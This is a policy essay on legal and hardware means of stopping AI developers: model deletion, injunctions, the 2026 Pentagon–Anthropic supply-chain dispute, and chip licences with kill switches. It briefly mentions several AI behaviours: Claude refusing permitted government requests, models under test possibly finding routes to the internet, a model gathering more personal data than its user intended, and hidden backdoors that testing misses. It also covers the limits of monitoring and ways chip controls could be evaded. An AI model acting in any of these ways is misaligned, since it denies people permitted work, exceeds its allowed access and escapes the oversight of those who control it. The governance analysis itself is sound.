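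Deleting a model removes the benefit of breaking the law to build it. A fine might be less than the model is worth, so a company that kept the model could treat the fine as the price of the misused data. But both orders came years after the conduct began, when Everalbum had already closed its app, and the models were small and specialised.

The same remedy would be much harder to apply to a model like GPT-5.6. Its developer may have trained it on trillions of words. The misused data might be a tiny part of them, and engineers have no reliable way to remove its influence from the weights, so a court would have to choose between deleting the whole model and leaving it alone. In its 2023 complaint, the *Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models, but a judge would probably hesitate to take a product away from hundreds of millions of users if money could compensate the publishers. When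 Anthropic settled a case over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

A court would also struggle to confirm that a developer had deleted a model. The company's executives could swear that every copy was gone, and they would risk prosecution if they lied. But weights are easy to copy, and an outsider would have trouble finding a hidden copy on a server or showing that the company had trained a later model on the deleted one's outputs.

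### What courts do quickly and slowly

The fastest orders against OpenAI have been about names. In June 2025, iyO, a small audio company, got a restraining order against OpenAI's use of the name "io" for a hardware venture. Five months later, Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, won an order stopping OpenAI from using "Cameo" as the name of a feature in its video app, Sora. The table compares these cases with slower ones, including California's 2020 suit against Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law in the same San Francisco court.

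| Case | What the plaintiff wanted | From suit to first ruling on an injunction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iyO v. OpenAI | Stop using a name | 11 days | Granted, and OpenAI removed the name from its website |
| Cameo v. OpenAI | Stop using a name | 24 days | Granted, and OpenAI renamed the feature |
| California v. Uber and Lyft | Treat drivers as employees | 97 days | Granted, but never took effect |
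| Musk v. OpenAI | Halt the restructuring | 211 days | Refused |
| California v. OpenAI | Make testing safer | No reported ruling after 19 days | Pending |

The trademark cases moved quickly because the law was familiar and the orders were easy to obey. The injunction against Uber and Lyft, by contrast, required them to change their whole business, and they threatened to stop operating in California instead. An appeals court suspended the injunction hours before they were due to leave. It upheld the injunction in October, but the companies had paid to promote a ballot measure exempting them from the law, and voters approved it in November. OpenAI could similarly press Congress to override state law.

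California's rules on appeals also favour simple prohibitions. If a judge forbids a company to do something, the ban normally stays in force during an appeal, but if the judge orders it to do something new, an appeal usually suspends the order automatically. An order not to run hacking tests on any computer that could reach the internet might therefore apply at once, while an order to build a better monitoring system might have no effect for a year or more.

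### Can a judge supervise a safety process?

Judges do supervise technical companies, but slowly. In 2002, a court approved a settlement in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The settlement required Microsoft to explain to competitors how their software could communicate with Windows. A committee of three software experts had access to Microsoft's source code and had a staff of engineers to test the documentation. Most of the terms were due to expire in 2007, but the documentation was still inadequate, so the court extended them, and they ended in 2011.

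A less cooperative company can delay a court order and weaken its effect, as Apple did. In September 2021, Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting purchases, which left developers little reason to use them. In April 2025, more than three and a half years after the original order, and after months of hearings and a dispute over internal documents, the judge held Apple in contempt and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges.

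A safety process for AI agents would be harder to supervise than either. Apple knew how to comply, but OpenAI's own research suggests that nobody yet knows how to monitor the most capable models reliably. A judge can't sensibly order a company to do something no one can do, and developers replace their models so often that detailed instructions would soon be out of date.

The judge could instead forbid the dangerous activity until the company shows it has met a condition. For instance, the judge could bar OpenAI from testing models for hacking ability until an independent expert chosen by the court confirms that the test computers have no route to the internet. The expert would still need enough staff and access, and might miss a route that the models would find. But OpenAI would have a strong reason to cooperate, because arguing would delay its tests. The judge would only have to decide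 whether the expert had given approval, which is much easier than deciding whether OpenAI's safety process was good enough.

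## The Pentagon's attempt to override Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk" and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic lost military business but kept both restrictions. The case is unusual because most outsiders who override an AI developer want it to be more careful.

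### Two limits and one demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive hacking, for example, but it always prohibited two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept these two but agreed to drop most of the others.

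The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the emails that followed between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. An agency might therefore carry out mass surveillance without breaking a promise to act lawfully.

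The department argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. If so, accepting them would have changed little for the department. But it can rewrite its own policies without Anthropic's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

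Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the department used Claude, so officials could probably have ignored both without Anthropic finding out. But they wanted the legal right to decide for themselves how to use Claude.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
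| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the label |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| March 26 | The San Francisco judge issues a preliminary injunction |
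| April 8 | The Washington court refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| August 27 | The San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the department |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because Claude could not easily be both too dangerous for the government to use and too important to do without.

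Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 pm on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon, a defence contractor, from hosting Claude for anyone. Michael did not finish the four-page memo justifying the designation until March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

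Agencies with no role in warfare, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, dropped Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but the March injunction blocked most of them.

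The surviving designation still had a large effect. In March, the department's chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which gave them until early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the move off Anthropic was nearly complete. When the Washington court ruled two weeks later, it was already too late for a victory for Anthropic to save most of that work.

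### Two laws, two courts, two results

Hegseth relied on two statutes with different procedures for court review, so Anthropic had to sue twice (Mayer Brown, 2026).

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| What the secretary can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a product from the department's information systems, including those its contractors use |
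| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that global supply chains had left military computers open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the law did not let him ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

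Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on the officials' words. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive, ruling two to one that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. The court also held that the 2018 law requires no bad intent, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

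The evidence about the government's motive is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it accepted the term. But the government later told Lin's court that, whatever the contract allowed, it would worry about Anthropic secretly altering Claude. If that was the real fear, accepting the term would not have removed it. The ban on all business with military contractors is also hard to explain as a response to a contract dispute, and Lin seems right that it was meant as a punishment.

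The two courts also emphasised different technical facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the department needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. This creates a risk, because the department tests each version before use but could miss a hidden behaviour. Every AI supplier poses the same risk, however, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

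Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements show what threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

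Anthropic got little protection while it waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. In April the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They still refused to suspend the designation, because they were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The court ruled on the case 200 days after Anthropic sued, which was fast for an appeals court but longer than the 180 days the department had allowed for removing Claude.

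Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's can both stand because they concern separate designations. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider bans remain unlawful under Lin's ruling. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant the request for a rehearing, which it was apparently still considering. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and appeals courts reject most such requests.

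### Could either law force Anthropic to change Claude?

A supply chain designation lets the government stop buying a company's product and bar its contractors from using it in certain work, but it cannot compel the company to change a model or its terms. The pressure comes from the lost business and the warning to other companies. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

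The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more coercive. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. Another part lets the government demand information. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests. A company that wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible can face a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

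Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has decided how far it reaches. The answer probably depends on what he ordered:

- **Supply the existing model first.** The Act clearly allows the government to put its own orders ahead of other customers'.
- **Supply it without the two limits.** This is doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government could reply that the phrase means things like price and payment. Commerce can also direct a company to accept an order it would otherwise be free to reject.
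- **Train a new model that never refuses.** This would be hardest to defend. The same rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could also argue that the government was dictating what its model expresses.

The closest precedent is weak. In March 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to produce ventilators, but the company was already preparing to make them and did not contest the order.

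An order to drop the contract terms might not have been enough, because a model's training can make it refuse tasks that the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. In such cases the government would need the developer's engineers, and it is much harder to force people to do careful research than to force a company to deliver a file.

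### The June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump set a rule for all suppliers of AI to the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

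The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a company is bound only if it signs a contract containing such a clause. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it. This is more proportionate than the label, because the government can set its terms in advance and stop buying from a company that rejects them, without also calling the company a saboteur.

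The rule would change little for a copy of Claude that the department runs itself, since Anthropic already could not switch that copy off. It would matter more for hosted access, which a company can always cut off. A promise not to cut off access would not remove the company's ability to do so, so to meet the demand in full it would have to hand over a copy or let someone else control the servers.

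Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, discovers that somebody has hidden a backdoor in its model. It can withdraw the model from the public the same day, but if the navy runs its own copy to plan supply routes, Larkfield can only warn the navy and ask it to stop. The navy would probably agree, because a backdoor endangers its own ships. It wouldn't have that reason to agree if Larkfield objected to what the navy was doing with the model.

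The rule also makes recalls ordered by outsiders less effective, since a developer told to withdraw a model could not switch off the government's copies. The government could still remove them itself, but the department that relied on the model would have a strong say in the decision.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the export-control order led Anthropic to cut off everyone, including allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the United States had thus imposed on its allies the kind of cutoff it would not let any supplier impose on its own forces.

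### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut its funding, but neither can remove Amodei. If each supplier set its own rules for war, commanders would have to follow a different private policy for each one, and those policies could change with a company's management. Michael said that Anthropic had once suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, but that would be unworkable in a battle.

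Officials also worried because an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off support. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it, but a commander could still reasonably want more than a supplier's assurance.

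Anthropic's case rests on the ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. An engineer who thinks a bridge can't carry tanks should be able to decline to certify it, even if the army has the right to cross. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Its refusal did not stop the military from doing anything lawful with AI, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

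These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin accepted that the department may choose whatever supplier it likes. The government still makes the final decision if one of several suppliers refuses, or if it buys elsewhere. It went wrong when it tried to damage Anthropic's business with everybody else.

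The case would be harder if only one company could supply a system that the country needed to defend itself, because its refusal would amount to a veto over policy. Congress could then reasonably allow the government to compel the company, but it should do so openly, with compensation and a time limit, rather than leave officials to read that power into a law about supply chains.

### Designing a power for the next government

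Congress wrote the supply chain laws to protect military computers from sabotage, and a later administration used them against an American company that had openly refused a contract term. Anyone drafting a new power over AI should expect future officials to test its limits in the same way. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

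The most useful protection would be to let a regulator use its safety powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but not to make a developer remove a safeguard or permit a use the developer considers unsafe. The drawback is that the regulator could not order the removal of a harmful safeguard, such as a filter that stops a hospital from fixing its own software. The government could still publish evidence of the harm or buy a different model, which is slower than giving an order but much harder to abuse.

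A one-way power would still give officials something to bargain with. A secretary could suspend a model for a plausible safety reason, then offer to lift the suspension if the company changed its military terms. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to state the conditions for ending it, which helps, but Congress should also require those conditions to address only the danger that justified the order. Because the military is also a customer, its only role in the decision should be to provide evidence.

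Writing about the export-control order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) proposes that the rules should be public, that companies should know in advance how to follow them, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors most clearly fails the last requirement. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 law also makes the second hard to meet, because a company can't easily know which of its contract terms a future secretary will treat as a security risk.

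Written reasons and early access to a court also matter. Lin could find retaliation largely because Trump and Hegseth had insulted Anthropic in public and Michael had put his complaints about the press in a memo. A more discreet administration could have done the same and left much less evidence. Congress could make this harder by requiring officials to show a technical danger before a penalty takes effect and to explain why they are not acting against other companies whose models pose the same danger.

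## Licences enforced by the chips

A company can ignore an order from a regulator or a court, at least for a while. Some researchers therefore propose that AI chips should run certain work only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence, a short coded message that only a licensing authority can produce. The authority would stop a developer by not renewing its licences. No AI chip on sale appears to work this way.

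Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip's work and can block it. The processor could require a licence for all work, or only for some, such as very large training runs. They argue that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to stop renewing its licence. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could therefore block a signal to stop, but blocking a licence renewal would only shut the chip down.

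### From request to expiry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed account of a licence. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit all over the chip, each controlling something essential, such as the routing of data. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the function it controls does not work.
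2. The block generates a new random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation.
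6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its function until another licence arrives.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because it matches an old random number. Copying the chip's keys doesn't help either, because only the authority has the secret key.

A licence could also run for a fixed time, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead recommends a budget of operations, which limits the size of a training run. But a time limit sets a definite end date, whereas a developer with a budget could leave some chips idle and use their allowance after being refused another licence.

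### Thirty days or one

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has 20,000 chips, and on March 1 they all receive licences that expire on March 31. On March 2 the authority learns that the model Larkfield is training can help design a dangerous virus, and decides not to renew the licences. Larkfield can still use the chips for another 29 days. If the training run is due to finish on March 25, the refusal comes too late to stop it.

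Shorter licences reduce the delay but make accidental shutdowns more likely. The table assumes that one renewal in 10,000 fails and that nobody fixes the fault before the old licence expires.

| Licence valid for | Chips renew with | A refused developer can go on for | Outage that every chip survives | Chips stopped by accident each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days left | 5 to 30 days | 5 days | about 29 |
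| 7 days | 2 days left | 2 to 7 days | 2 days | about 146 |
| 1 day | 12 hours left | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | about 1,460 |

With daily licences, four chips a day would stop by accident, and one stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. The real number would probably be higher, because engineers would have hours instead of days to fix each fault. Any extra time that protects honest users during an outage also lets a developer who has been refused a licence keep running its chips for longer. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses its allowance when it loses power, so a power cut would leave a whole data centre waiting for new licences.

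Even a licence that has to be renewed daily could take longer to stop a developer than the Commerce Department's letter took to stop Anthropic, though Anthropic chose to obey the letter.

### Who has to sign

The authority need not be a single government. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an agreement in which several states jointly set the rules that chips enforce. Under k-of-n approval, a new rule takes effect once it has at least $k$ of the $n$ votes. Its opponents can therefore block it with

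$$n-k+1$$

votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as $n-k$, which is one too few. If a rule needs four votes out of five, a single opponent leaves four in favour, and the rule passes.

Suppose the United States and China have two votes each, and the EU, India and Japan have one each, making seven in all.

| Votes needed to pass a rule ($k$) | Votes needed to block it | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
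| 7 | 1 | Any of the five |
| 6 | 2 | The United States or China |
| 5 | 3 | Nobody |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

If $k$ is 5, the other four members could outvote China and pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly there. If $k$ is 4, the United States and China could impose rules on everyone else. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so they mostly discuss a simpler system in which a few major states or blocs must all approve each rule. Its drawback is that the government least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be.

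The choice of $k$ has the opposite effect on licences, because a chip stops if its licence lacks the required signatures. If all five governments had to sign every licence, any one of them could shut down anyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one signature from any of them could be enough, so a chip would stop only if they all refused. That would protect a company from a hostile government, but also a reckless company with one friendly government.

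A government with a veto over new rules could also cause a shutdown by blocking them and waiting for the old ones to expire. Each set of rules would last perhaps one or three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. To prevent such a shutdown, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. If only one approval were needed, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

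They also propose a baseline ruleset, a short list of uses a chip would still allow after its licence or rules had expired. It could cover groups of chips too small to do anything very dangerous, and specific work that the authorities had already signed as safe. A hospital could then keep running an approved model while Larkfield's training run stopped. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. But with such a ruleset, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction, so chips might keep running an approved model indefinitely even if it later proved dangerous.

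### What exists so far

Manufacturers might be able to add licences to some existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. This would be much faster than redesigning the chips, but less secure, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Someone with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks the firmware's signature.

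Purpose-built hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Checking a chip's location would be easier than licensing the chip. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that a method for estimating location from signal delays has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed software that gives operators a rough location for its newer Blackwell chips. Neither the method nor the software lets an outsider stop a chip.

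US lawmakers have moved away from chip licences. In 2025, according to Reuters, Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Foster now co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which is mainly about detecting smuggling. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, and periodic inspections could count as that mechanism.

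The bill also states that it does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause only prevents officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, although Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* describes it as a ban on kill switches. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

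Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches. Its trade association called even the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). That is a reason to doubt industry claims that a security feature is impossible, though tracking is much simpler than licensing.

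Chips already sold would remain a problem. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, today's chips would provide only about 8 percent of the total computing power after three years. But those still working could still train models like today's. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering these older chips, inspecting data centres and recalling some chips to add the new hardware. They would probably exempt gaming chips.

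### Objections and replies

**Tampering.** An owner can spend years trying to tamper with a chip in private. Petrie proposes making the attacker defeat thousands of separate blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about half a percent of an H100. The aim is to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Defending against a government is a more ambitious goal. Aarne and Petrie also propose random inspections, because they don't expect early enclosures to be perfect. They admit that a flaw in the firmware could let someone unlock huge numbers of chips at once.

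A developer might also avoid the rules without tampering with the hardware. If only large training runs need a licence, it could train many smaller models and combine them. Petrie and colleagues think this approach would limit the combined system's capabilities. They would also require developers to report their runs so that a regulator could look for suspicious groups of runs.

The authority's secret key is a single point of failure. If somebody destroyed every copy, the licensed chips would stop for good, and a thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence. The last is the most important, because backups alone would give thieves more targets. For network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and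 satellite links or hand delivery in an emergency.

**Abuse by the authority.** Aarne and Petrie accept that global control over computing would have significant potential for abuse. They rely on approval by several states and on the baseline ruleset to limit abuse. They also argue that governments will build such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that governments with that view would impose some kind of control anyway.

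The last argument is weak, because chip licences would make control much easier to use. Today, a government that wants to stop a company has to issue an order, which a court can review. With licences, it could let them expire, and the company would have to persuade a court to order a renewal. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic would have been far more frightening if he could also have let the company's chip licences expire. A licensing statute could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons for a refusal and temporary licences during an appeal.

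**States refusing to depend on others.** China's government has already denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), although those bills would not let Washington switch off a chip. The United States would be just as reluctant to depend on China, since President Trump objected in his June memorandum even to American suppliers being able to disable the military's AI systems.

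Aarne and Petrie reply that rival blocs could inspect an open design together, or each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip working only when the two agreed. They also offer a simple model of why states might stay in an agreement. Suppose a government values winning an AI race at $u$ times the status quo, a race has a probability $d$ of ending in catastrophe, and a government that breaks the agreement first would otherwise win with probability $w$. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, it should keep the agreement when

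$$u(1-d)w<1.$$

With $u=1.5$ and $d=0.1$, cooperation is stable as long as $w$ is below about 74 percent. If winning is worth twice the status quo, the limit falls to about 56 percent, and a small head start would be enough to tempt a government to stop cooperating. The model also shows a drawback of enforcing rules through chips. A state that secretly learned to unlock its own chips would gain a bigger lead, because the rules would still bind its rivals.

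### Ordering a data centre to cut off service

Many developers rent computers from a cloud provider, which can suspend the developer's account, shut down the machines running the model and block access to the stored weights. This takes hours and needs no new hardware. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern AI computing, and Petrie and Aarne accept that cloud providers could check how customers use chips under domestic rules.

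A hosting provider can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after about a day's notice, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned with another host about five weeks after going offline. Amazon made this decision itself, but a developer could also switch providers if a government order covered only one. Switching would be harder for a frontier developer than it was for Parler, because few companies have enough spare chips.

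The authority would still need a legal basis for the order. A federal injunction against a developer can already bind its provider, but a regulator without a court order would need a statute that covers providers. An emergency power to suspend a model could apply to providers as well as the developer, so that the model could still be stopped if one of them refused.

An order to a provider works less well against a company that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. The authority would have to send officials inside or get the electricity supplier to disconnect the site, which might also shut down email and hospital records. Such an order is also of little use abroad. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to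 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). These export licences control sales but can't switch off a chip that has already arrived.

Chip licences would therefore add most where officials cannot reach the building, for instance if smugglers have moved the chips or a foreign government is protecting the developer. But owners in those places would also have the most freedom to tamper with the chips, and their governments would have the least reason to accept chips that someone else could turn off.
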